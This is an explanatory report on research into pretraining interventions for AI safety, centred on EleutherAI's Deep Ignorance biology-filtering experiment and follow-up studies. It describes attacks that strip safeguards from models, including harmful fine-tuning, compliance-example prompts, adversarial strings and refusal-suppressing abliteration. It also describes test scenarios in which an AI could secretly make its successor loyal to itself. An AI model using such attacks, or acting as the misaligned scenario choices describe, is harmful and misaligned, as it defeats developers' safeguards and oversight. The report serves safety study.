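# Public research on pretraining interventions: why it matters and what stands in its way outside frontier labs

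## What pretraining interventions are, and what makes research on them public

A pretraining intervention is a change to the data, the order of the data or the objective in the first stage of a language model's training, meant to change what the finished model knows or does. For instance, a developer might delete text about dangerous biology from the training data so that the model never learns it. The only sure way to test whether such a change works is to train matched models from scratch, with and without it. Few groups outside the large AI companies can pay for that, and the companies publish little of what they find.

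### The stages of training

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model starts with random weights (the numbers that determine its output) and learns to predict text from a very large corpus, most of it from the web. The text reaches the model as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. For each document x, training adjusts the weights to increase the quantity

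log π(x) = Σⱼ log π(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

where π(xⱼ | …) is the probability that the model gives to the token in position j after the tokens before it. The formula has no term for truth or harm. A model gains as much from predicting an insult correctly as from predicting a theorem, so it learns to produce both.

Annealing, or midtraining, is a short last phase of pretraining on higher-quality or specialised data. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering that later sections describe, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used 50 billion of each model's 550 billion training tokens for this phase. Post-training follows and includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example requests and answers, and refusal training, in which it learns to decline harmful requests. Both are forms of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Anyone who holds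 a model's weights can fine-tune it further. The boundary between the stages is not sharp. Kyle O'Brien, who led the pretraining work for *Deep Ignorance*, has the impression that a good part of the midtraining data for Olmo, a model family from the research institute Ai2, resembles its later fine-tuning data.

### Why an early change may last

A model that has learned to refuse a question usually still has the answer in its weights, and further fine-tuning can bring it out. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews evidence that as few as ten adversarial examples are enough to make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. One likely reason is that safety training mainly alters the first few tokens of an answer. The review also describes theoretical work on why fine-tuned models tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and their co-authors wanted safeguards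 that were more tamper-resistant, meaning that it takes more training to restore the removed capability. In the earlier work they survey, attackers could consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

If a model never saw the relevant text, an attacker has to supply the knowledge, which takes more data and effort than uncovering knowledge the model already has. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a model with a search tool can look up what it never learned.

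Two papers from 2023 gave early public evidence that pretraining has lasting effects on a model. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small models of 124 million parameters (weights) on text with a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence. This cut the average toxicity score of the models' output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Introducing the markers only for the second half or the last tenth of training gave worse results. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on corpora that differed in age, filtering and sources. They found that models pretrained on data from the wrong years did worse even after fine-tuning on up-to-date examples.

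In the toxicity experiment, the same classifier supplied the labels and scored the output, so the output improved by that classifier's standards. The effect of old pretraining data was real but modest, at about 0.4 points for each year of mismatch, compared with 2.8 points for a one-year mismatch in the fine-tuning data. *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, a forum post on the history of the idea, dates the start of a two-year lull in academic papers to about this time.

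The newer literature mostly supports making changes early. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) cites recent studies in which models with safety built into pretraining retained it substantially better through later fine-tuning than models given safety only in post-training. However, *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, the gains from safety post-training survived later training for helpfulness. O'Brien also reports that one early change, including favourable text about AI in pretraining, did not help against the misalignment that appears after fine-tuning on examples of risky advice.

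### Kinds of intervention

Data filtering removes chosen documents from the corpus before training. The original version of C4, a widely used public collection of web pages, left out every page with a word from a list of obscenities. More recent filters use a classifier, a small model that scores each document, and drop documents that fall on the wrong side of a threshold. When Longpre and colleagues applied a toxicity classifier to C4, the mildest threshold kept 98 percent of the data and the strictest kept 61 percent. Models trained on more heavily filtered data generated less toxic text but were also worse at recognising toxicity, a drawback for content moderation.

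Developers can also add documents. In a 2026 study, Tice and colleagues, including O'Brien, removed almost all discussion of AI from the corpus of a 7-billion-parameter model, on the theory that models may imitate the misbehaving AI described in their training data. This helped modestly. Adding synthetic documents that portray AI favourably helped far more, and the team did not make filtering a central recommendation.

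Rewriting keeps the subject matter of a harmful document but changes its presentation. Much of the current practice comes from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), by Pratyush Maini and colleagues. A language model turns a page of harmful instructions into a passage that keeps the useful facts and explains why acting on the rest would be dangerous. It turns the worst pages into short conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and is refused, so that refusals appear throughout pretraining.

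Labelling keeps the text and adds a marker for its quality or harmfulness. In the simplest case, from Korbak and colleagues, the model trains on sentences marked "good" or "bad", and the operator prompts it with the "good" marker at the time of use. Maini's team inserted a warning marker at random points in harmful documents. The probability that a model trained this way assigns to the marker as the next token can serve as a running estimate of whether its own text is turning harmful, and a search procedure can discard candidate answers in which that probability is high.

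Developers can keep all the training text and change the objective. Korbak's team tested an objective that lowers the probability the model assigns to tokens in unwanted sentences. It worked well against toxicity but had little effect on leaks of personal information.

The last kind of intervention concerns timing. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced the rewritten and labelled data from *Safety Pretraining* at the start, after 20 percent or after 60 percent of a 600-billion-token run. Until then, the 1.7-billion-parameter models trained only on safe text. With ordinary text generation, introducing the data at 20 or 60 percent gave the safest models straight after pretraining. With the search procedure that relies on the warning marker, introducing it at the start worked best. Models that got this data earlier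 also trained on more of it, but safety did not rise steadily with the amount, which suggests that timing has an effect of its own.

Sam's team also trained a model only on safe text from beginning to end, and with ordinary generation it was the least safe of the set. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, however, did lose the targeted biology knowledge. They suspect the results differ because filtering affects precise facts and general tendencies differently. Precise facts come from a small number of documents, so a model trained without those documents lacks the facts. A tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime needs no precise knowledge, and a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour in order to avoid it. Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis directly at large scale.

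### Why a causal claim needs a baseline run

A finished model is the product of many choices, including its size, corpus, number of training tokens and post-training. If a company filters its corpus and the model it releases does badly on a biology test, the filter may be responsible. But the corpus may also have contained little science to begin with, the company may have trained the model too briefly, or refusal training may have taught it to avoid the questions. Comparing it with another company's unfiltered model does not identify the cause, because the two will differ in all of these respects.

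Measuring the effect of a pretraining intervention requires a baseline run, in which researchers train a second model identically except for the intervention. Any difference in the results is then the effect of the intervention, apart from chance variation between runs. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) use the term "controlled pretraining experiment" for training a model from scratch with a targeted change to the data, the architecture or another part of the process. If a released model was trained on filtered data, an outsider who does not know what the data was cannot train a version without the filter, and so cannot measure what the filter did, however thoroughly they test the released model.

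A model with published data and settings can serve as a baseline. Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained OLMo-2-1B, one of Ai2's models, with ten modifications that together affected 1.8 percent of its 210 billion training tokens. They compared the result with the original model, so they had to pay for one training run instead of two.

Even a proper baseline may not show why a filtered model performs worse. One of the toxicity filters that Longpre and colleagues tried left 76 percent of C4 and lowered performance on question-answering tasks by 2 percent on average. They conceded that the loss might come simply from having less text. A third model, trained on a random 76 percent of C4, would have helped show whether the amount of text removed or its content caused the loss. O'Brien's team and Korbak's team instead trained their filtered models on some documents more than once, so that every model trained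 on the same number of tokens.

### Degrees of openness

How much an outsider can learn about a model depends on what its developer releases. Lambert (2026), who helped build Ai2's models, sets out the usual distinctions in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard.

- With access through an interface only, as for Claude and the main GPT models, users send text to the company's servers and receive text back. They can test behaviour, but the weights stay with the company.
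- An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek's models, is one that anyone can download and run. Researchers can examine its internal workings and fine-tune it, which makes it possible to measure tamper-resistance. The training data usually remain secret.
- A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and code, and usually with checkpoints, copies of the weights from intermediate points in training. EleutherAI's Pythia, Ai2's OLMo and Hugging Face's SmolLM belong here. Other groups can repeat the training with one thing changed.

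Some models fall in between, such as Nvidia's Nemotron models, for which Nvidia releases much of the training data but not all of it. The licences of some open-weight models also set conditions on commercial use. For pretraining research, the important distinction is between open weights and full openness, because researchers can't do a baseline run without the training data and settings.

### Fully transparent research

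Releasing a model, even with all its data, is different from reporting an experiment. A developer could publish a filtered corpus without ever having trained a model on the unfiltered data for comparison. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind much of the work, lists what it found missing from developers' accounts of filtering for safety in a companion article to its paper *Deep Ignorance*: the method, the amount of data removed, and a precise measure of the effect on the model's capabilities. Two years earlier, Longpre and colleagues had similarly complained that developers who named their filtering procedures at all rarely explained why they had chosen them or what difference they had made.

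Full transparency should also include reporting failed attempts. If researchers publish only their successes, other groups will overestimate the method and repeat failures that may each have used a lot of computing time. O'Brien and colleagues included a section on their failed experiments with synthetic training documents. They released their models, code and other data, but withheld their dataset of filtered pretraining data as a precaution against misuse.

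In a 2025 online discussion of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien called for more "public and fully transparent research into pretraining interventions" because he found the positive and negative findings hard to reconcile. Anthropic had just published a filtering study that reached the same broad conclusion as *Deep Ignorance* by different methods, while OpenAI had reported negative results. He especially wanted to see how the effect of filtering changes as models grow. The results might not conflict, because the laboratories may have removed different material or different amounts of it, or measured success on different tests. To find out, an outside researcher would need those details from every laboratory involved.

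## How a controlled filtering experiment is run

*Deep Ignorance* is the fullest public example of a controlled filtering experiment. Researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the University of Oxford released it in August 2025 and published a revised version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They wanted to know whether a model trained without text on dangerous biology would lack that knowledge but keep its other abilities, and whether it would still lack it after someone tried to teach it the missing material.

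### A stand-in for dangerous knowledge

As a stand-in for real weapons knowledge, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public test of 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. The questions test knowledge of facts, in areas such as virology and genetic engineering, that are harmless in themselves but that a weapons maker would need to know. A high score does not show that a model could help someone build a weapon, which might also require it to interpret images or use tools. Using a stand-in allowed EleutherAI to be relatively open about its data and results.

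WMDP-Bio also comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the sensitive topics and 66,360 papers on general biology. The sensitive papers were a source of test questions. *Deep Ignorance* used the sensitive papers as examples for building its filter, and later as training material for attacking the finished models.

The filter, the attack and the test therefore share a source. The attack is demanding because it trains a model on the papers behind the test. But the shared source also made filtering easier than it would be for most developers, who have no such collection of labelled papers and must first decide what counts as dangerous. The team used the score on the existing test as its target instead of trying to settle that question.

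### Building the filter

The filter begins with a blocklist. The team used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to extract specialised terms from 15,231 of the sensitive papers, then used the same model to judge whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. The team also dropped terms that were common in ordinary biology, and kept only those with at least 40 percent of their occurrences in the sensitive papers. This left 6,178 terms. A program searches every document for them and flags any document that contains two or more. The search is simple text matching, so it needs no graphics processors. It left 91.58 percent of the pretraining documents unflagged.

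A classifier can then check the flagged documents. The team fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, to estimate the probability that a document contains the sensitive knowledge. A classifier trained only on scientific papers might miss the same facts in a lecture or an exam, so the team had a language model rewrite the papers in those forms. The training data also included web documents that Llama had labelled.

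From these parts the team built two main filters:

- The strong filter uses the blocklist alone and discards every flagged document. It removed 8.42 percent of the documents in pretraining and 9.36 percent in annealing.
- The weak filter is identical in pretraining. In annealing, the classifier reviews the flagged documents and keeps those it scores as harmless, so the filter removed only 4.96 percent.

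Both filters remove a lot of harmless text. In a trial on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98 percent of the sensitive ones. But when the trial included ordinary web pages, only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were sensitive. The classifier rejects a document if any part of it scores above 0.0105, roughly a 1 percent probability.

The team published random samples of what the weak filter removed from the annealing data, including a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The team did not measure the error rate on the real training corpus because that would have required labelling a very large number of documents.

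If the team had said only that it "filtered for biological risk", readers would not have known whether it removed 1 percent of the corpus or 10 percent, or how much of the removed text was harmless. These details affect how to interpret the results. The filter removed a great deal of harmless text, but the models still performed about as well on general tests, as the scores below show. EleutherAI concluded that removing too little is probably a more common problem than removing too much.

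The filtering itself is cheap. The most expensive version, with the classifier reviewing flagged documents in both phases, used 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. One training run used 3.14 × 10²², so filtering added

2.62 × 10²⁰ / 3.14 × 10²² ≈ 0.83 percent

to the computation. About half of that went on having a language model write extra training examples for the classifier. Almost all of the cost of such an experiment therefore lies in training the models.

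### Training models that differ only in their data

Every model has 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as EleutherAI's earlier Pythia 6.9B. Each trained on 500 billion tokens from DCLM, a public English web corpus, and then on 50 billion tokens of annealing data. Half of the annealing data was web text the models had not seen. The rest was mostly scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and question-and-answer examples.

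The team kept all other settings the same, including the learning rate, the batch size and the total number of tokens. With the weak filter, it also replaced the documents removed from the annealing data with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved. This kept the amount of scientific text similar, because the filtered model might otherwise have done worse at biology just from being trained on less of it.

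The unfiltered baseline also had to score above chance on biology questions, because otherwise the filtered models could not have scored lower and the experiment could not have shown whether filtering worked. So the team put more science into the annealing data than Ai2 had used for OLMo-2, and trained the baseline until it passed 50 percent on the original WMDP-Bio. The team spent the rest of its computing budget, part of a $476,000 contract, on filtered versions.

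Even so, the baseline is weak for its size. It scored 52.79 percent on the full test, compared with 67.32 percent for Ai2's OLMo-2 7B and 72.43 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These comparisons, which the team reported, show that the filter was working against a moderate amount of biology knowledge. A later section discusses whether the results hold for larger models.

### Repairing the test

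WMDP-Bio is a poor measure of knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Three language models scored between 50 and 55 percent when given the four answers without the question. At least one of them probably hadn't memorised the test, because its reported training data ended before the test became public.

The team dealt with this in two ways. It first removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, and called the remaining 868 the robust subset.

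Much of the strongly filtered model's apparent knowledge came from questions that are easy to guess. It scored 39.91 percent on the full test, but 49.14 percent on the questions that the team removed and only 34.68 percent on the robust subset.

The repair probably also removed some real evidence. On the 405 questions it removed, the unfiltered model scored 73.33 percent, 24 points more than the strongly filtered one, while the gap on the robust subset was only about 9 points. Filtering should have made little difference on the 405 questions if the models had answered them by tricks alone. Knowing some biology evidently helps a model spot the true statement among four, even without the question. The robust subset may therefore understate how much knowledge the filter removed.

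The other repair was to hide the options, in what the team calls a cloze test. For a question q and a possible answer a that is n units long, the team computed

score(a) = (1/n) Σⱼ log π(aⱼ | q, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁)

which is the average log probability that the model gives to the answer as a continuation of the question. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by the length stops short answers from winning merely because they have fewer units to predict. The model never sees the four answers side by side, so it cannot compare them. Some questions make no sense in this form, for example those with "all of the above" as an answer. The team left out 197 of them and kept 1,076. Random guessing still gives 25 percent.

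The filter might also have removed exam-style documents, leaving the filtered models with less training on multiple-choice questions. That alone could have lowered their scores. To check, the team trained the baseline and the weakly filtered model further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents to which it had applied the blocklist. On the robust subset, the baseline gained 2.07 points and the filtered model gained 1.96. The gap between them hardly changed, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain it.

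### What the filters changed

The table gives the scores before any attack. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The general average combines MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading comprehension. The last row comes from the model card published with EleutherAI's baseline model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. That row is for a model whose training data was filtered with a much more lenient classifier, which removed only 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents and 2.02 percent of the annealing documents.

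| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | WMDP-Bio, robust subset | WMDP-Bio, no options shown | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist (strong filter) | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist (weak filter) | Blocklist and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
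| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |
| Lenient classifier | Lenient classifier | 38.02% | 29.37% | 44.13% | 55.83% |

All the filtered models score lower than the baseline on the targeted biology. EleutherAI's article on the study describes the scores of its best filters as near random chance, which is true only when the prompt omits the answer options. On the 1,076 questions in that format, the models trained with the four stricter filters all score within 2 points of 25 percent, where the standard error is about 1.3 points.

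On the robust subset, the same four models score between 34 and 37 percent, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is clearly above chance. They may have kept some knowledge that shows only when they can compare answers, or they may be using clues that the repair did not remove. A reader who saw only the test without options would think the filter had removed everything the test measures.

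Comparing the lenient and strong filters shows roughly how the effect grows with the amount of text removed. The lenient filter removed about a ninth as many pretraining documents but produced more than half of the strong filter's drop in score on the test without options. The rest of the drop required removing far more text, most of it probably harmless.

Filtering reduced general knowledge only slightly. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter lowered it by 0.1. The general average rose for most of the filtered models, but this is not good evidence that filtering helps. Almost all of the weak filter's gain comes from a 7-point rise on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage. The baseline's LAMBADA score also rose by almost 10 points after the brief extra training on multiple-choice questions, which suggests that this score changes easily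 for reasons unrelated to filtering. Readers could not see this from the average alone.

The team did not report a second unfiltered run, so the results don't directly show how much two identical runs would differ by chance. However, all five filtered models in the table score well below the baseline on both versions of WMDP-Bio, so chance is unlikely to explain the main result. Chance is harder to rule out as the explanation for differences of a point or two between filters.

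The team also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on a forbidden topic. A variant adds adversarial training, which trains the model to withstand disturbances to that activity. On the unfiltered model, this variant lowered the robust score to 27.42 percent and the score without options to 24.44 percent. By these scores, it looks at least as good as filtering, and it doesn't require training a model from scratch. The case for filtering therefore depends on how the methods compare when someone tampers with the model.

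### Resistance to further training

The team measured tamper-resistance by training its finished models on the sensitive papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. It counted a filtered model as tamper-resistant if the model still scored below the baseline afterwards.

The filtered models met this standard. Their scores rose after training on the papers but remained noticeably below the baseline. Models protected only by circuit breaking returned to the baseline after a small amount of further training. Even harmless training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. Ordinary users often adapt open-weight models to their own data, so they could remove a fragile safeguard by accident.

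The one exception among the tampering attacks changed the models' internal activity but not their weights. It was surprisingly effective against filtered models on the multiple-choice test, but it did not work when the options were hidden. The team suspected that the attack had made the models better at guessing from the options without giving them new knowledge.

Calling a model "tamper-resistant" means little unless the reader knows how much tampering it survived. In the ten earlier studies that the team compared with its own, the longest attack ran for 3,000 steps, and several ran for fewer than 20. At about the same time as the team's study, OpenAI researchers reported extensive attacks of this kind on their own open-weight models but did not give the number of examples or steps, so nobody can compare the two sets of results.

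Ten thousand steps is not many in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and the team acknowledged that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. The team expected attackers to be limited more by a shortage of good training material than by computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and material on real weapons might be much harder to assemble. But the team did not know how the quality of an attacker's data affects the result, and left that to later work.

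EleutherAI uses the word "resistance" deliberately and does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. Such tests also show only what the attempted attacks could achieve, and a better attack might recover more. Stephen Casper, a co-author, made a stronger claim in a University of Oxford announcement, saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The results do not support a claim that strong, because scores rose during the attacks.

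### Where filtering did not help

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. To measure this, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of sensitive papers. The models answered each question both with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summary but did almost as well as the baseline when they had it.

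Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts the model's handling of the topic wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking were less likely to give the right answer even when the prompt contained it. But adding plain circuit breaking to the strongly filtered model also lowered its MMLU score from 43.21 to 39.45 percent, according to EleutherAI's model card. Circuit breaking with adversarial training lowered it less, to 42.08 percent.

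When the team both trained the models further and supplied the text, every model answered well, including those that combined filtering with circuit breaking. If the team had tested each attack only on its own, the combined defence could have looked secure, because filtering resists further training and circuit breaking resists supplied text.

In a footnote to the original paper, the team played down the danger from supplied text, arguing that a person with a search tool could read the same material without a model. O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, has since withdrawn that argument. He writes that it assumed the kind of chatbot common in mid-2025, whereas people now get a lot of help from AI agents even with work they already know how to do. His scores have not changed, but he worries that the paper "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering" and thinks it should have stressed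 more that filtering alone cannot make an open-weight model safe.

Filtering also did little to change a model's behavior, as opposed to its knowledge. The team tested this on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, one of which had been trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to train into complying with harmful requests, and it was much easier to manipulate with a prompt containing examples of compliance. These results fit the team's view that filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies, although the team warned that results from models this small may not hold for large ones.

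### The attempt to plant false knowledge

The team also tried adding false information as well as removing true information, but this failed. They thought it might make the model even harder to teach, because an attacker would have to correct the model's mistakes as well as fill the gaps. The idea seemed promising because Anthropic had earlier changed a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents.

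Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two false versions of the sensitive papers. One contained errors that a non-expert would not notice. The other was close to nonsense and replaced the technical content with school-level biology. The team mixed these documents into the annealing data of strongly filtered models.

The false documents seemed to slightly slow the models' learning during further training, but only on the multiple-choice test. They did not help on the other tests, and in many cases they raised the models' scores on the targeted biology, the opposite of what the team wanted.

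The team suggested two possible explanations but tested neither. The false papers still read like biology, so they may have taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better. Claude also rewrote each paper separately, so the errors did not match across papers, and the models may never have formed a consistent false belief. The team concluded that planting false knowledge is difficult at this scale and would need more carefully designed documents.

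The result also shows that simple multiple-choice tests can mislead in this kind of experiment, because a model's score may rise after it trains on deliberately false text.

### What the team released and withheld

The public release covers most of the experiment:

- There are 18 models, including the unfiltered baseline, models with different filters, models with circuit breaking and the two models trained on false documents.
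- Models from the pretraining stage come with 101 checkpoints each, and models from the annealing stage with 11. The circuit-breaking models have no intermediate checkpoints.
- The code for filtering and evaluation is public, along with the training settings.
- The unfiltered pretraining and annealing data are available to download.

The team withheld the documents that its filters removed. It also blacked out the parts of its published prompts that describe biological threats, including the criteria it gave Llama for labelling documents. Access to WMDP-Bio's sensitive papers is controlled, and researchers must register.

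Other groups can therefore examine the models, repeat the tests and train a new model on the same data with a different filter. But they cannot easily check the original filter's mistakes, because the paper prints only a few removed documents from each source. These are enough to show that there are false positives but not how common they are. A researcher could build a similar filter from the published description and run it on the unfiltered data, but it would make somewhat different choices. Without the original list of removed documents, the researcher could not tell how different.

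## What released data, code and checkpoints let others check

Along with its paper, a research group can release its model weights, training data, code and settings, intermediate checkpoints and training logs. Each lets outsiders check something the others do not.

### What each released part is for

Released weights let outsiders test a model under conditions its developers did not try, but the weights of a single model are not enough to show what caused its behaviour. *Beyond Safe Data*, from Tsinghua University, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on text with short safety judgements inserted between passages. This model resisted attacks better than SafeLM, the final model from the *Safety Pretraining* project, which has the same size and architecture. The two models also differ in their other pretraining data and in their post-training, so this comparison does not show how much the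 inserted judgements contributed. To find that out, the researchers had to train their own baseline without the judgements.

Other researchers can use the training data to see what a model could have learned and from which documents. They can also use the same text to study a different question. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), for example, filtered the web corpus DCLM for discussion of AI, after EleutherAI had filtered it for biology.

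With both weights and data, researchers can trace an ability to particular pieces of text. *Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for doing this, includes a case study on EleutherAI's strongly filtered model. The team trained the model further on 130 million tokens, most of them from the sensitive WMDP papers and the rest from EleutherAI's released annealing data. They then estimated how much each token had contributed to the model's score on the robust subset of WMDP-Bio. To check the estimates, they retrained the model without the most influential 10 percent of tokens, which raised the error on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they left out a random 10 percent. The filtered model is a convenient starting point for this kind of study because it had learned little about the subject beforehand. Such estimates could help developers remove single passages instead of whole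 documents.

Code and settings show exactly what the researchers did, which a paper can leave unclear. EleutherAI's paper describes its filter in one sentence as looking for documents with two or more blocklisted terms, but in the next as acting only on documents with more than two. A reader has to check the code to see what happened to documents with exactly two.

Intermediate checkpoints let researchers see when during training a model changed. One of the models that Tice and colleagues trained received extra documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions. It seemed to become better behaved during midtraining, even though the team was still adding such documents. Researchers could not have seen this from the final weights alone. They can also continue training from a checkpoint with one thing changed, which takes less compute than training from scratch.

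Logs record how a run went, including any interruptions and changes. In 2022, Meta published a training logbook for OPT, which Lambert lists among the important models for research. In a controlled experiment, logs can show whether two runs stayed matched. For instance, if a team had to restart the run on filtered data at a lower learning rate, the filter would no longer be the only difference between the models.

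### Reruns, retests and new settings

People use the word "replication" for several different checks:

- In a rerun, researchers train the models again with the same data, code and settings, perhaps changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. A rerun shows whether the original result came from chance or from a mistake in carrying out the experiment. It needs almost everything the first team had, including the computing budget.
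- In a retest, researchers apply new tests or attacks to the models that the first team released. This can show that the original measurements were misleading, and it needs little more than the weights. It cannot show whether a second pair of models, trained in the same way, would differ as much as the first pair did.
- Researchers can also test the claim in a new setting, with other models, another subject or another corpus. This shows how far the claim extends. If the result differs, though, the cause may be hard to find because several things have changed at once.

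The studies below are retests, tests in new settings or new experiments that reuse released data, code or checkpoints. None is a full rerun of an earlier experiment.

### The retest of the Safety Pretraining models

EleutherAI retested another group's work when it ran the tests mentioned earlier on two *Safety Pretraining* models. One model was trained on filtered data and the other was its unfiltered baseline, and both had already learned to follow instructions. Maini's team and another group had each found that filtering out harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate with prompts. This seemed to contradict EleutherAI's own success with filtering biology text, and EleutherAI could use the released pair to investigate.

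The researchers attacked both models in several ways. They put examples of compliance in the prompt, searched for text strings that would trigger it, disturbed the models' internal activity and fine-tuned the models on 3,900 harmful requests with harmful answers. They then gave each model 250 new requests and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge whether each answer was an attempt to comply and how useful it was.

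The team also found that circuit breaking protected both models fairly well. Training the models to answer harmful requests with plausible but useless instructions had little effect.

EleutherAI took the results as support for its hypothesis that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for propensities (general tendencies such as toxicity). It also pointed to another group's study, which had reached similar conclusions about knowledge with models of up to 500 million parameters.

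The retest supports the claim about propensities, but it does not show that the difference between propensities and knowledge explains the outcome. The biology models were four times as large as the 1.7-billion-parameter ones, were trained on different data and had no instruction tuning. Any of these differences could have affected the outcome. A direct test would remove both kinds of text from the same corpus and train models of the same size on the filtered versions.

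Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) used more of the *Safety Pretraining* release in another retest, *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*. Maini's team had published versions of the model made with different parts of the recipe, including filtering alone and filtering combined with rewritten text, warning markers or example refusals. The retest gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, before and after applying a known technique that suppresses a model's refusals while it is running.

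The version with filtering alone lost refusals. The version with rewritten text but no markers or refusals at first refused the most harmful requests, but later answered many of them. The version with the full recipe retained its refusals best. Refusing is a propensity, so these results fit EleutherAI's hypothesis. But the study is small and not fully independent, because Sachin Goyal also worked on the original project.

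Knowledge may also be less simple than the hypothesis suggests. *Beyond Safe Data*, by a Tsinghua team, tested filtering in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. A sentence could name a drug and then its effect, or an effect and then a drug that causes it. The team counted a sentence as harmful only if it started from a dangerous effect and named a drug that produces it. They removed these sentences and trained models of 135 million parameters on the rest, which still included ordinary warnings about side effects.

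The filtered model could still answer harmful questions. Attacks succeeded 30.6 percent of the time when the attacker supplied the beginning of the answer, and 43.2 percent of the time after harmless fine-tuning. The model had apparently learned to reverse the warnings. When the team removed the warnings too, both success rates fell almost to zero, but accuracy on safe questions dropped from 73.5 to 53.9 percent.

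Real biology is far less regular than this artificial world, so the percentages do not apply to it. But the experiment shows that a precise fact can survive filtering if the remaining documents imply it. *Deep Ignorance* may have avoided much of this problem by removing so much text related to its subject.

### Reusing released parts in Alignment Pretraining

Tice and colleagues used released data and models for their experiment, introduced in the first section, on how text about AI affects a model's behaviour. Most of the work took place at Geodesic Research, a small group in Cambridge. O'Brien co-authored both this study and *Deep Ignorance*, so the new study is not an independent check of his earlier work.

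The team compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters:

- The unfiltered baseline started from EleutherAI's unfiltered pretraining checkpoint, so the team did not have to pay for that part of the training again.
- The filtered model trained on data from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. The blocklist flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data and 7.9 percent of the midtraining data. The team filled the gap by repeating other documents.
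- A third model trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents about misaligned AI, which made up about 1 percent of its training tokens.
- A fourth model received the same proportion of documents about AI systems that face a difficult choice and act well.

To measure the effect, the team wrote 4,174 short scenarios with the help of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each offers an acceptable action and a misaligned one. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the new system loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI that designed it. The team based 2,671 scenarios on articles and similar material, and wrote synthetic documents about comparable situations. It based the other 1,503 on textbooks and wrote no matching documents, to see whether the effect would carry over to unfamiliar situations.

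The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model chose the misaligned action, before post-training.

| Model | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| With added documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| With added documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped almost as much in scenarios without matching documents as in those with them. The advantage also remained after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with the good examples.

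The documents about misaligned AI had a much weaker effect. They made no difference in the textbook scenarios, and after post-training the model trained on them behaved better than the baseline. This fits poorly with a simple version of the theory, in which models copy whatever AI behavior their training data describes.

The filtered model's results also bear on EleutherAI's hypothesis. Choosing a misaligned action is a propensity, yet filtering reduced it by 14 points in one set of scenarios and 18 in the other. So filtering can change some propensities, at least in a model that has not been through post-training. Filtering may just be a weak way to change them, and adding examples a stronger one.

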